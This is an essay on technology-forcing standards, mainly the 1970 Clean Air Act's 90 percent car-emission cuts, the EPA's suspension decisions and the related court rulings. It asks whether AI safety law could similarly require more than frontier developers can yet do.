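# Technology-forcing standards: laws that require more than industry can yet do, and whether AI safety law could work this way

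## What a technology-forcing standard is, and the claim it is said to refute

A technology-forcing standard is a binding requirement that companies cannot meet with the technology ready for use when the government sets it. A legislature or regulator sets a level of performance and a deadline, and the industry has until then to invent, perfect or buy what it needs. The best-known example is the United States Clean Air Act of 1970, in which Congress ordered a 90 percent cut in the main pollutants from new cars when it was not clear how anyone would achieve it. Federal and state authorities have also tried the approach on crash protection, power stations, electric cars, motor fuel and diesel engines. Some of these standards clearly succeeded, others openly failed, and some companies cheated on the diesel rules.

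These cases are relevant to the laws governments have begun to write on the safety of the most capable general-purpose AI models. The companies that train these models, known as frontier AI developers, do not yet have methods that would guarantee that the models behave safely. One view is that such laws can only require what developers already do. A more general worry, called the cap claim here, is that any rule limits effort once enacted, because firms do what it requires and no more. Technology-forcing standards appear to refute the cap claim because they require more than anyone was doing, but whether they do depends on exactly how the claim is stated.

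Definitions of technology forcing differ on how far the target must be beyond what industry can already do. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) describes an emissions limit with a deadline, which firms can meet with technology that works in an experiment or a pilot but that nobody has yet developed for wide commercial use. Johnson's *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (2016) describes standards for which no technology existed when Congress acted. A regulator setting Johnson's kind of standard is betting that firms can find a device that works, rather than only scale up one that already works in tests. According to Lee, Hounshell and Veloso's *Innovation and Technology Policy* (2007), the regulator must know enough about the technology and the industry's capacity to innovate to pick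 a level that prompts invention without driving firms into something needlessly expensive or something that fails.

### Standards that follow technology

Regulators ordinarily set feasibility-based standards, which require only what existing technology is already known to achieve. The National Research Council recounts a clear example from Los Angeles in the 1950s. Kenneth Hahn, a county supervisor, wanted to require emissions-control devices on cars sold in the county. The county's lawyers told him that any such rule would be "arbitrary, capricious, and void" until somebody had perfected a satisfactory device and put it on the market.

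Under this doctrine, the law can require a device only once it is on sale, so an industry that does not want the requirement has a reason not to sell the device. In 1969 the federal government sued the three big Detroit carmakers, charging that they had colluded to suppress emissions-control technology. *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (Hart 2018) cites the suit as a sign of how sluggish their response had been, though the suit by itself does little to prove collusion.

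Congress was also cautious when it first authorised national car standards in 1965. The responsible cabinet secretary was to set limits "giving appropriate consideration to technological feasibility and economic costs" (quoted in Van Orden, *National Emissions Standards Act (1965)*). The secretary extended limits that carmakers already had to meet in California to the whole country from model year 1968. According to the National Research Council, carmakers complied by using leaner fuel mixtures, altered spark timing, some recirculation of exhaust gas, and valves that sent leaking crankcase gases back into the engine.

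Miller and Solomon's *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations* dates technology forcing to California in the 1960s, before any federal use of it. If this is right, a limit can force technology in one place, while a similar limit adopted elsewhere a few years later merely follows it. The National Research Council notes that European authorities long required new vehicle emission controls only after those controls had succeeded in the American market. To tell whether a standard is technology-forcing, one therefore has to know what engineers could do when it passed, as well as the limit it set.

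In 1970 Congress dropped the feasibility wording from the instruction to set car standards. The new text, reproduced in Schlager Group's *Clean Air Act Vehicle Emissions Standards*, required the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set standards for any pollutant from new cars that in his judgment contributed to air pollution endangering public health or welfare. Senator Edmund Muskie, the bill's chief sponsor, told the Senate that the law might ask industries to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time", and carmakers testified that what it asked of them was impossible.

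### Performance standards, design standards and "best available" clauses

A performance standard sets a required result, such as a limit on grams of carbon monoxide per mile, and lets the firm choose the method. A design standard prescribes a particular device or method. Johnson treats an open choice of technology as an important feature of the 1970 Act, but either kind of standard can force technology, as Lee and colleagues say. A government can demand performance that current technology cannot reach, or it can demand a specific device that is only partly developed but that experts expect to work once engineers have perfected it. In both cases the firm cannot comply by buying an existing product. Hahn's proposal in Los Angeles was a design standard, and it too would have been technology-forcing if the county had adopted it before a good device existed.

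Performance and design standards differ in who bears the risk of a bad choice. Under a performance standard, each firm chooses how to comply and has an incentive to pick the cheapest method. Under a design standard, the regulator chooses, and if the choice is poor, a whole industry spends its research budget on the wrong device. The argument for design standards is that naming one method can cost less than having every firm explore several, at least where the regulator knows enough to name it. Lee and colleagues cite the economist Robert Leone's observation that a performance level taken from a prototype often works as a design standard in practice, because everyone can see which prototype the regulator had in mind.

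Johnson, drawing on the historian Lee Vinsel, describes a performance standard as a criterion together with a testing protocol. Firms design their products to pass the test, so if the test poorly reflects ordinary use, a firm can meet the standard without reducing the underlying problem.

Many pollution laws require the best available technology, which is less ambitious than it sounds. The federal water pollution law, as counsel read it to the U.S. Supreme Court, required "best practicable control technology currently available" by 1977 and "best available technology economically achievable" by 1983. Part of the Clean Air Act is similar. In *West VA v EPA* (2022), the Court described the EPA as choosing an emission level by what plants can achieve with "the best existing technologies and methods". Broadly, the regulator finds the plants with the lowest emissions and sets the limit at or near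 what their equipment achieves. Other firms must then catch up, which may be well worth having, but the leading firm already meets the limit, so no firm has to do something that has never been done. A duty to follow the "state of the art" works the same way.

Hart, relying on a 1979 analysis by Wesley Magat, concludes that clauses of this type may spread the best current practice without pushing firms past it, and he cites the 1990s rules on chlorine in paper-making as an example. Lee and colleagues, following the economists Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, explain that this is because firms generally earn no financial reward for creating better equipment, even where the law expects them to upgrade as it appears. Innovating can even leave the leading firm worse off, because if the regulator tightens the limit whenever the best plant improves, the leader's research raises its own future obligations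 along with everyone else's. A firm that holds a patent on the improvement and can sell it to its rivals is better off, and suppliers who do not themselves pollute may have the strongest motive to innovate.

Whether a requirement to use the "best available technology" forces new technology depends on what counts as "available". *Environmental Rule Making in Action*, an article in Resources, uses "technology-forcing" to mean laws with this requirement. According to the article, "best" and "feasible" are hard to apply in practice because experts disagree on whether a new process has proved itself commercially. Johnson credits a "best available" requirement in the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act with helping to bring about workable scrubbers, the devices that remove sulphur from a power station's flue gas. An agency can therefore force technology under such a clause by counting a pilot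 plant as available, but the clause does not oblige it to do so.

### The origin of the term, and *Union Electric*

Environmental lawyers were using the term "technology-forcing" by 1975. A monograph by Bonine had it in the title that year, according to a student note in a Columbia law journal, *The Limits of Judicial Review Under the Clean Air Act*, and in April it appeared in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Train v. Natural Resources Def. Council* (1975). The fullest judicial account came fourteen months later in the Court's *Union Electric Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Union Electric ran three coal-fired plants around St. Louis. Missouri had limited their sulphur dioxide emissions in the clean-air plan that the 1970 Act required of every state, and the EPA had approved that plan in 1972. When the agency found the plants in violation two years later, the company asked a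 court to overturn the approval, arguing that it could not comply. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for a unanimous Court, replied that Congress meant claims of infeasibility to be "wholly foreign" to the EPA's review of a state plan. He relied on the history of the bill. The House had wanted health-based air standards met within a reasonable time, the Senate had wanted them met within three years whether or not that was possible, and the Senate's deadline had prevailed. Marshall wrote that Congress designed the requirements to make polluters develop devices that "might at the time appear to be economically or technologically infeasible".

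The ruling concerned a state plan for power stations, and different rules applied to the car limits. In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court listed the car section among the parts of the Act that expressly let the EPA consider technology and cost. Van Orden therefore overstates the break of 1970 when he writes that the Act removed cost from the agency's decisions on car standards. The car programme was technology-forcing because Congress wrote the 90 percent figure into the statute.

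Under the Court's ruling, a company could not have a court strike down the whole requirement in advance as impossible, but the state and the EPA could still consider infeasibility. A company could argue it to the state while the state drafted its plan, or ask the state for a variance afterwards, as Union Electric had done. At the governor's request, the EPA could extend the three-year deadline by two years, or postpone a compliance date by one year if the plant was essential to national security or to public health or welfare. The EPA could also respond to a violation with an order that set a reasonable time to comply and took good-faith efforts into account.

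Justice Lewis Powell, joined by the Chief Justice, agreed on the law but disliked the result. Union Electric claimed that low-sulphur coal had become too scarce and expensive, that no reliable scrubber existed, and that the unreliable ones would cost more than $500 million to install and over $120 million a year to run and finance. If all that was true, the statute required a large city's electricity company to shut down. Powell supposed that some government would find a basis for keeping the plants open, though he could find none in the Act. His remark shows the weak point of technology-forcing standards, which is that a polluter may reasonably expect never to face a penalty that would hurt the public more than the polluter. Kramer's article *The 1977 Clean Air Act Amendments* describes the 1970 strategy as "all-or-nothing" for such plants, and its title raises the question of whether the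 1977 amendments were a tactical retreat from it.

### Three versions of the cap claim

People who say that enacted rules cap effort may mean any of three things.

They may mean that rules freeze existing practice. A regulator must be able to defend a rule, and the safest defence is that some firm already does what the rule requires. The rule therefore reflects what the industry knew how to do when it was drafted, and it stays in force as knowledge advances. This version of the claim has the best support in the literature on regulation. Hart and Magat say something close to it about "best available" standards, and Lee and colleagues make the same complaint about rules built on off-the-shelf technology, though none of them presents it as true of all rules.

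Or they may mean that firms stop at the required level, whatever it is. Each further unit of pollution control costs money, and customers seldom pay extra for cleaner air that they share with everyone else, so a firm that has complied has no commercial reason to go further. The economists behind Lee and colleagues' account also argue that firms earn little by exceeding a goal, though they allow that a firm may gain some public recognition. Michael Porter of Harvard Business School and his collaborators argue instead that regulation can lead managers to discoveries they would otherwise have missed. Hart retells their example of 3M, which faced a rule to cut solvent emissions by 90 percent and went beyond it by finding a way to coat its products without solvents. This is only one company's story, and Hart reports that economists have generally not confirmed Porter's larger thesis that regulation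 leaves firms better off. Hart's own review suggests that firms are more likely to innovate if they expect the limit to tighten, since going beyond the current rule then helps them meet the next one.

The remaining version of the claim is about timing. It holds that a regulatory threat, meaning the prospect of a rule that nobody has yet enacted, draws more effort from firms than the rule itself. Before a rule is enacted, a firm does not know how strict it will be, and good conduct may persuade legislators to soften or drop it. Both facts give the firm reason to do more than the eventual law would have required. Enactment removes these reasons, because the firm then knows what the rule requires and has nothing left to avert. Economists have built formal models of this bargaining between firms and legislators.

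The historical evidence on this point is thinner and mixed. Johnson remarks that in the 1970s even companies facing regulation wanted the government to settle on its rules, and that uncertainty could look like a greater threat than the regulations. This shows that uncertainty troubled firms, but not that it made them work harder, since a firm in that position may just as well lobby or wait. The 1969 collusion charge suggests that the industry responded to the prospect of strict limits by holding technology back. A later episode in Lee and colleagues' account fits the claim better. Before stricter federal limits took effect in 2004, carmakers agreed to a voluntary national programme with tighter limits than the federal ones then in force. In exchange, the EPA offered to end their uncertainty with stable rules and closer agreement between federal and Californian standards.

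The same reasoning applies to AI. A statute drafted today from the tests that frontier developers already run and the documents they already publish could make those the norm for years. A developer that has passed every required test has no legal reason to pay for a better one. A developer that fears a severe law, but doesn't know what it would require, may spend on safety partly to show that no law is needed, and it loses that motive once the law exists.

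A historical case can refute one of these claims without refuting the others. A technology-forcing standard that works shows that rules need not freeze existing practice, because the rule was not based on existing practice. It is no evidence against the claim that firms stop at the required level. An industry could meet a limit that once seemed impossible and then do nothing further until the next law, so the limit would still act as a cap. Testing the claim about threats requires comparing what firms did before enactment with what they did after it, and records of the earlier period are usually poorer.

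### Four questions for each case

The cases that follow differ in industry, decade and outcome, and four questions make them comparable.

1. What did the rule demand, and how far was that from what firms could do when it passed? Without this one cannot say whether the rule forced technology or followed it.
2. Who could postpone it, and on what proof? Many such laws contain a suspension clause, which lets a regulator put off the standard if stated conditions hold, sometimes with a weaker interim standard in the meantime. Hart counts a credible threat of enforcement, and a low chance that higher authorities will make the regulator relax, among the conditions that favour innovation.
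3. What did firms do? They can invent, buy from a supplier, lobby, sue, wait or cheat, and often the same firm does several of these at once.
4. What happened after the industry met the target? Either firms went on improving without a new rule, or progress waited for the next one.

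## The 1970 Clean Air Act: a 90 percent cut in car emissions by 1975

Congress set the 90 percent target after California had spent a decade trying gentler methods. In 1961 carmakers voluntarily fitted every new car sold in the state with crankcase valves, which they later used nationwide. They then did little to develop other controls, according to *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007). California at first required devices to control exhaust gases only after state officials had certified workable ones.

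In 1964 California certified four exhaust devices, all from independent firms, which allowed it to require exhaust controls on 1966 models. Carmakers had called that date too early, but in August 1964 they announced that they would meet it with controls of their own. An article from the Air & Waste Management Association (2009) recounts that they used none of the four certified devices. Many of the independent developers then left the field, complaining that the California process was too unreliable to justify the investment. The carmakers had evidently needed less time than they claimed, but the suppliers who exposed this earned nothing from it. If a rule takes effect only after outside firms prove a technology, fewer of them will probably try to develop one the next time.

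Collusion may also have slowed progress. In 1969 the federal government brought an antitrust suit against General Motors (GM), Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. According to The Pop History Dig, a popular history website, the government alleged that from 1953 the defendants had agreed not to compete on pollution control, so that no company would introduce a device unless the others consented. The companies settled by consent decree, so no court decided whether the allegation was true.

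By then, federal officials had lost patience with voluntary progress. In 1967, the responsible cabinet secretary told Congress that the technology tended to "meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand". His testimony appears in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the main court ruling on the car limits, by the federal appeals court in Washington. More than a year before the Act, the carmakers had also agreed at the White House to reach "clean car" goals by 1980. Senator Muskie recalled this agreement in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), a hearing record that also reproduces the EPA's most important decision on the limits. Muskie said the Act brought the deadline forward.

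### What section 202(b) required

Section 202(b) of the Act, which became law on 31 December 1970, required hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions from 1975 model cars to be at least 90 percent below the levels allowed for 1970 models. Nitrogen oxide emissions from 1976 models had to be 90 percent below the level of 1971 cars. The hydrocarbons are mostly unburned fuel, and they react with nitrogen oxides in sunlight to form smog. Carbon monoxide is a poisonous gas that forms when fuel burns only partly.

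The EPA converted the percentages into limits of 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides. A car with no controls emitted about 8.7, 87 and 3.5 grams per mile. The hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide cuts were measured from 1970 models, which already had some controls, so those two limits were about 95 percent below the level of an uncontrolled car.

Manufacturers had to show that their cars would stay within the limits for 50,000 miles, which the law treated as a car's useful life. They could not sell a model without an EPA certificate, and they faced a penalty of up to $10,000 for each car sold without one, far more than most new cars then cost. They also had to guarantee the emission controls and recall any model if a substantial number of its cars exceeded the limits in use.

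Congress knew that it might have asked for too much, and included a suspension clause. The EPA's administrator could postpone the 1975 limits for one year if he determined that:

1. the postponement was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare;
2. the company had made all good-faith efforts to comply;
3. the company had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough to comply in time;
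4. a study by the National Academy of Sciences, and other information before him, had not indicated that the technology was available.

The Academy, an independent body that advises the federal government, was to study the question continuously, which gave the EPA technical judgment from outside the industry. If the administrator granted the extra year, he had to set an interim standard at the lowest emissions that available technology could achieve, taking its cost into account. Only Congress could postpone the limits for longer than a year.

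The law alarmed people at GM. John Hrinevich, who worked in the metallurgical laboratory of the company's spark plug division, recalled "a lot of fear, because we didn't know how to do it" in Environmental Protection's *Converting the masses* (1999), a trade magazine article. He added that thousands of people had worked on the problem. He was one engineer speaking nearly thirty years later, but his account suggests that at least some people at GM expected the government to enforce the law.

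### The refusal of 1972

Volvo applied for a suspension in March 1972, and GM, Ford, Chrysler and the truck maker International Harvester soon followed. William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first administrator, held hearings in April and turned all five down on 12 May.

The evidence before him came from about 500 test cars. Carmakers had run 384 of them, and firms that made catalysts and other exhaust devices had run 116. Only one car had emissions within the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits, and no car had been driven the full 50,000 miles. The EPA therefore could not point to a vehicle that complied. It predicted instead that the companies could build one, using a formula that the D.C. Circuit later examined closely:

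emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

By 4,000 miles an engine is broken in and its emissions are fairly steady. The deterioration factor is how much dirtier the exhaust becomes as the catalyst ages. EPA engineers also raised the emissions figures to allow for traces of lead in petrol and because production cars would probably be dirtier than hand-built prototypes. They lowered the figures on the assumption that owners would replace the catalyst once. On these figures all three big carmakers could comply, so Ruckelshaus concluded that the companies had not proved the technology unavailable.

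The EPA based its prediction on one Ford car, one Chrysler car and one hypothetical GM car. For the Ford, it used deterioration factors of about 0.8, which assumed that emissions would fall as the car aged, whereas the Academy had used a factor of 2.5. GM had done little testing of the type of catalyst the EPA thought best, so the agency took the emissions of GM cars without a converter and calculated what they would have been with one that other companies, chiefly Ford, had tested on their own cars.

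The Academy had reported in January 1972 that the necessary technology was "not available at this time". It thought that larger manufacturers might still produce cars that qualified if the rules allowed for catalyst replacement, low-lead petrol was on sale and the EPA averaged results across production cars. Both sides used the report to support their case.

### *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*

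The D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the EPA on 10 February 1973. Judge Harold Leventhal, writing for the majority, first rejected the industry's broadest argument, that a technology is "available" only if it exists when a company applies for the suspension. Carmakers needed about two years to prepare a factory for a new model, and their own engineers admitted that they could keep improving a design during that time. The EPA could therefore count progress it reasonably expected, though it could not rely on a "crystal ball".

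Leventhal then divided the burden of proof. The companies had to produce their test data and show that the technology was more likely than not unavailable, and they had done so because no car had passed. The EPA then had to give a reasoned case that its method of prediction was reliable, but it had left too many of its assumptions unexplained. Leventhal imagined the agency's use of a single test car being defended on the grounds that one working light bulb is enough to prove the principle of electric light, but he replied that the EPA did not yet have even one car that had worked.

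The court put this burden on the agency after comparing the harm that two possible mistakes would do. Giving carmakers an extra year they didn't need would do little harm to the air, because 1974 models already emitted 80 percent less hydrocarbon and 69 percent less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars. Wrongly refusing the extra year could seriously damage the economy. It might also make the air worse, if buyers kept their old cars because the new ones were expensive and drove badly.

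George Allen, an EPA enforcement official, had compared the same mistakes and reached the opposite conclusion. He reasoned that if the agency refused a suspension and the industry then failed to meet the standard, the agency could still relax it. If the agency granted an unnecessary suspension, companies would have relied on it and the year would be lost. His approach could help keep pressure on firms, but only if they don't act on the knowledge that the agency will relent.

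Leventhal was concerned with this knowledge. In theory the EPA could have shut down any carmaker that missed the limits in 1974. Roughly one American job in seven depended on the car, and the court said the power "would undoubtedly never be exercised". Muskie himself had told the Senate he expected Congress to act if a shutdown looked likely. If even one of the three big companies missed the limits, they would probably be relaxed late, to the level the slowest company could reach.

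Such a relaxation would have hurt the company that had done most to comply. The record suggested that this was Ford, which had concentrated on the more effective kind of catalyst while GM relied mainly on another. Ford would have paid to equip its factories for a limit that no longer applied. Its cars would also have been harder to sell, because the emission controls of the time reduced power and made engines hesitate. A company that foresaw this would have had good reason not to be first. Leventhal proposed deciding on the extra year early, before firms committed themselves, and holding firmly to the 1976 deadline. In his view, a limited safety valve would make the main rule easier to enforce.

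Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed that the case should go back to the EPA, but he did not think judges should assess the agency's engineering. He wrote that he did not know enough about matters such as deterioration factors to say whether the EPA had handled them correctly. He would have required the EPA to let others challenge its method before it decided, so that experts could expose the weak points.

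The same court gave the EPA more leeway eight years later, in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1981), when it upheld limits on soot from diesel cars that depended on an exhaust filter nobody had yet perfected. The judges said that the EPA could justify its forecast that the filter would be ready by answering theoretical objections to the device, identifying the main steps still needed to refine it, and giving plausible reasons to think that engineers could complete each step in time. The agency had allowed several years before the limits took effect, and it could correct itself if development went badly. In effect, the 1981 test lets a regulator rely on a credible development plan before there is a finished product. The test mattered more for standards set by the agency than for the 1970 car limits, because Congress had set those itself and the EPA had to defend only its refusal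 to postpone them.

### The decision of April 1973

Ruckelshaus held new hearings in March and announced his decision on 11 April. The evidence had improved a good deal in eleven months. Six cars from GM's latest test fleet had completed 50,000 miles. At the end, three met the limits and two came close. GM's witness Ernest Starkman testified, "We are on a very steep learning curve."

EPA staff also replaced the method the court had criticised. They analysed each engine family separately and ran repeated random simulations, totalling a quarter of a million calculations, to estimate how results would vary between tests and between cars. They reported only predictions in which they had 95 percent confidence. They predicted that GM could certify models that made up at least 93 percent of its sales, Ford 55 percent, American Motors and International Harvester 26 percent each, and Chrysler none.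 The figure for the whole industry was 66 percent.

GM was therefore well ahead of Ford by this measure, only two months after the court had worried about what would happen to Ford as the leader. The court's argument did not depend on which company led, but the reversal shows how hard it was for people outside the industry to judge what each company could do.

Ruckelshaus thought that 66 percent was too little to satisfy the basic demand for cars, but he granted the suspension mainly because of the risk of production problems. Carmakers expected to sell about ten million cars in the 1975 model year, and neither they nor the catalyst makers had mass-produced catalysts of this type. GM said that "serious unforeseen production problems are very probable". Ford claimed that making catalysts could go wrong in two to three times as many ways as making other new components.

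Ruckelshaus said he might have discounted these warnings if they had come only from the carmakers. But Walker Manufacturing, which made the metal containers for catalysts, gave the same warning in the strongest terms. He gave weight to its testimony because the company stood to gain from the early use of catalysts.

He set limits that would bring in catalysts on part of the fleet, rather than requiring them on every car or allowing the industry another year without them. He believed manufacturers could generally meet the interim standard for most of the country by modifying the engine. For California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, he chose limits intended to require a catalyst on every new passenger car with a conventional engine. The table compares these limits, taken from the decision as printed by the Senate Committee on Public Works, with those in the Act and those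 that finally took effect.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal limit, 1974 models | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| National interim limit, 1975 models | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| California interim limit, 1975 models | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Limits under the 1970 Act | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Limits in force for 1981 models | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

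Ruckelshaus feared that a single intermediate limit for the whole country, though simpler, would affect manufacturers unevenly. Companies behind in engine design might have needed catalysts on nearly all their cars, while those ahead might have needed none. The companies with the least advanced technology would then have gained most of the experience with catalysts and run most of the risk. Under the California plan, every manufacturer had to fit catalysts to a fraction of its output and could correct early faults on a small scale. California also had its own inspectors and enforcement powers, because the Act let it seek a federal waiver to set stricter limits than the rest of the country. It later used this waiver power to require electric cars.

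The California limits were performance standards in form, but Ruckelshaus had chosen the numbers to bring one device into production. A company could still comply without the device by using a different engine, and Honda and Mazda both planned to sell cars with such engines in the state.

### How the catalytic converter works

A catalytic converter sits in the exhaust pipe and cleans the gas after it leaves the engine. Earlier controls worked mainly by changing how the fuel burned. According to the National Research Council, some of them made cars harder to drive and increased fuel consumption. Some owners tampered with them for this reason.

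The converters of 1975 were oxidation catalysts. Exhaust passes over small amounts of metals such as platinum and palladium, on which leftover fuel and carbon monoxide combine with oxygen at temperatures where they would otherwise react too slowly. Hydrocarbons become water and carbon dioxide, and carbon monoxide becomes carbon dioxide:

2 CO + O₂ → 2 CO₂

The metal in a catalytic converter is not used up, but the exhaust gas must be able to reach it. The lead compound that refiners added to petrol to raise its octane rating coated the metal's surface, an effect engineers called poisoning. Carmakers could not remove the lead, so the EPA had to regulate the refiners too. Its rules called for petrol with no more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon to be generally available by July 1974, before the first catalyst cars went on sale. Chrysler estimated that making fuel without lead additives would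 add 4 cents to the price of a gallon, while a consultants' study put the extra production cost at less than a quarter of a cent.

An oxidation catalyst does little about nitrogen oxides. They have to lose oxygen, whereas the other two pollutants have to gain it. A three-way catalyst makes both changes at once, for example by letting carbon monoxide take the oxygen from nitric oxide:

2 NO + 2 CO → N₂ + 2 CO₂

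All three reactions work well together only if the engine burns about 14.7 parts of air to one part of fuel by weight, which leaves no excess of either. With more air, the nitrogen oxides keep their oxygen, and with more fuel, the catalyst cannot burn all the hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. Engineers solved the problem with an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and a small computer that continuously corrects the fuel supply, electronics that earlier emission controls had not used. With this closed-loop control, the three-way catalyst can remove more than 90 percent of each pollutant.

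Suppliers did much of the essential work. The chemical and petrochemical industries had used catalysts for years, and firms with this experience adapted them to treat exhaust. Engelhard Industries, Universal Oil Products, Matthey Bishop and W. R. Grace worked on the catalysts, and Corning and American Lava were among the firms that appeared with them at the 1973 hearings. Some designs held the catalytic metal on small pellets. Others used a single ceramic block, called a monolith, which had to be coated with alumina first.

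These suppliers also gave the EPA information it could not easily have got from the carmakers. They had run almost a quarter of the test cars in the 1972 record, and they could describe what their own factories could produce. But they were not fully independent of the carmakers, because they had only a few possible customers. Engelhard's representatives alleged that Chrysler had refused to buy from the company partly because of its forceful testimony at the 1972 hearings. Chrysler denied this. Ruckelshaus could not establish whether it was true, though he found Engelhard's account of one disputed meeting more probable.

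### Why GM and Ford invested more than Chrysler

*Implementing technology-forcing policies* (Gerard and Lave, 2005) studies how the Act brought these controls onto American cars. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of its argument, carmakers took the EPA seriously because it needed an Act of Congress to postpone the deadlines, whereas the agency responsible for airbags could postpone its own rule. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) argues more generally that how officials carry out such a mandate strongly affects how the technology develops and spreads.

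This account fits the early 1970s fairly well, although the EPA did have its one-year suspension. Lee and colleagues object that Gerard and Lave take the technology too much for granted by assuming that carmakers could develop suitable systems in the time allowed. Lee and colleagues argue that a device's first appearance is little evidence of how hard it was for carmakers and suppliers to make the whole system work.

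Credible enforcement alone also does not explain why companies under the same law behaved so differently. In each of the three years after the Act, Chrysler spent between a tenth and a sixth as much on emission control as GM or Ford. Relative to sales, its spending was about a third of theirs. GM and Ford were preparing fleets of catalyst-equipped cars for road trials, while Chrysler had no firm plans for one.

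The EPA obtained six volumes of Chrysler documents by subpoena that show the company trading off progress against cost. In spring 1972 its engineers rated Engelhard's monolith highest among the catalysts they had tried. In September Chrysler gave its main contract to Universal Oil Products, although it had never tested that firm's monolith on a vehicle. This saved about $5 on the price of a car. Two of the first three new catalysts failed badly in tests, which Chrysler blamed on engine faults. In March 1973 it committed all its purchases to Universal Oil Products, saving about another $7 per car on the part of its output still open to other bidders.

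Size may explain part of the difference. Chrysler spent about as much as American Motors in proportion to market share, and it devoted a similar share of its research budget to emission control as GM and Ford did. Ruckelshaus suggested that carmakers below a certain size might lack the capacity for such research. Another possible explanation, which the documents are consistent with but do not prove, is that Chrysler expected the government to accommodate whichever company was slowest.

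If Chrysler did expect this, it was right. The suspension clause required good faith, and Ruckelshaus had grave doubts about Chrysler's, but he found "with serious reservations" that the company met the test. The deciding factor was that a finding against Chrysler could close the company in 1975, harming its workers, its suppliers and the public. The penalty was therefore too severe to use, even though Chrysler seemed to deserve it more than any other company.

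The equipment was cheaper than the warnings had suggested. The Academy estimated in 1973 that the controls on a 1975 car with a catalyst would cost about $160 more than those on a 1973 model, including about $57 for the catalyst itself. EPA staff generally agreed. Ruckelshaus expected maintenance savings to roughly offset the extra price of unleaded petrol. GM predicted no loss of fuel economy, and Ruckelshaus found no significant evidence of a loss above 3 or 4 percent.

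All the applicants, including GM and Ford, had been slow to look beyond the conventional engine, although Congress had hoped the Act would lead them to study new kinds. Honda had redesigned the combustion chamber, and every Honda the EPA tested met the 1975 hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits easily, without a catalyst. Converting other manufacturers' factories to this design would have taken well over five years. Ruckelshaus believed that large numbers of 1975 cars could probably have met the limits if American companies had started on such engines early in 1971, though he admitted this was hindsight. The technology was therefore unavailable in 1973 partly because of choices the carmakers had made after the law passed.

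### What the industry achieved, and when

The National Research Council reports that about 81 percent of new light-duty vehicles had an oxidation catalyst in model year 1975, the original deadline. That was far more than the interim limits seemed to require. Ruckelshaus had expected manufacturers to need catalysts on all California cars but on only some models elsewhere.

Two facts probably explain the difference. To be able to meet the 1975 deadline, companies had already committed long-term to the factories and tools needed to equip their whole range, so they had the capacity when the limits were eased. Catalysts also let engineers clean the exhaust without making the engine run worse, which made them attractive even where the law did not strictly require them. The deadline had therefore changed what companies built before the EPA suspended it.

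After several postponements, Congress amended the Act in 1977 to delay the hydrocarbon limit of 0.41 grams per mile by five years, to 1980, and the carbon monoxide limit of 3.4 grams per mile by six years, to 1981. It also set the 1981 nitrogen oxide limit at 1.0 grams per mile, two and a half times the limit the 1970 Act had required, so the original nitrogen oxide target did not take effect in this period. By 1981, about 69 percent of new vehicles were in the category that the National Research Council labels "three-way catalysts and/or fuel injection", and the rest used oxidation catalysts.

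The industry was right that it could not supply the whole market with cars that met the full limits in 1975. The Academy had doubted in 1972 that it could, and in 1973 a majority of the Academy's committee thought a one-year suspension prudent. The EPA's own later figures left it uncertain whether a third of the market could comply. The industry's warnings about mass production were also reasonable, since independent suppliers shared them.

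The technology was closer than the carmakers said. In 1973 every one of them still told the EPA that effective catalysts were not yet available, but within two years most new cars had one, at a moderate price and without the damage to fuel economy that many had feared. By about the end of the decade, some production cars with three-way systems could meet even the original nitrogen oxide limit, which had been too strict for 1976.

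The delays do not show how much of the lateness was unavoidable, because once the interim limits applied, a company gained nothing under the law by reaching 0.41 grams early. At least 93 percent of GM's sales were likely to qualify in 1975, so GM might have met the original date or come very close. But the same limits had to apply to all carmakers, and Chrysler was far from ready.

Progress after 1981 is harder to attribute. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell report that governments did not tighten the limits again until the late 1980s, when California passed a stricter law. Congress followed in 1990. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, calculate that emissions per mile from new American vehicles have fallen by more than 99 percent since standards began in 1967. The limits of the 1970 Act account for much of this fall, and the rest came while governments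 were again tightening the rules.

The historian Ann Johnson argues, in an article for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016), that regulation made carmakers begin work on emissions and that innovation then continued on its own. Patent filings on emission controls are relevant to her claim, but they do not show that a company sold cleaner cars than the law required. In at least one case, voluntary work later became part of the rules. In 1981 GM and Ford began fitting computers that monitored the engine and its emission controls, mainly to make servicing easier. California regulators saw that these systems could help keep emissions low over a car's life, and later expanded them and made them compulsory.

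## Airbags: a mandate the agency could postpone

While carmakers worked on the 1975 emission limits, they also faced a technology-forcing standard on crash protection. The Department of Transportation first proposed it in 1969. In 1970 the department's safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), set a deadline of July 1973 for front seats, but the requirement did not cover every new car until model year 1990. No statute fixed the date, so the agency could move it by issuing a new rule. Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, counted about 60 official notices imposing, amending, dropping and reimposing the requirement.

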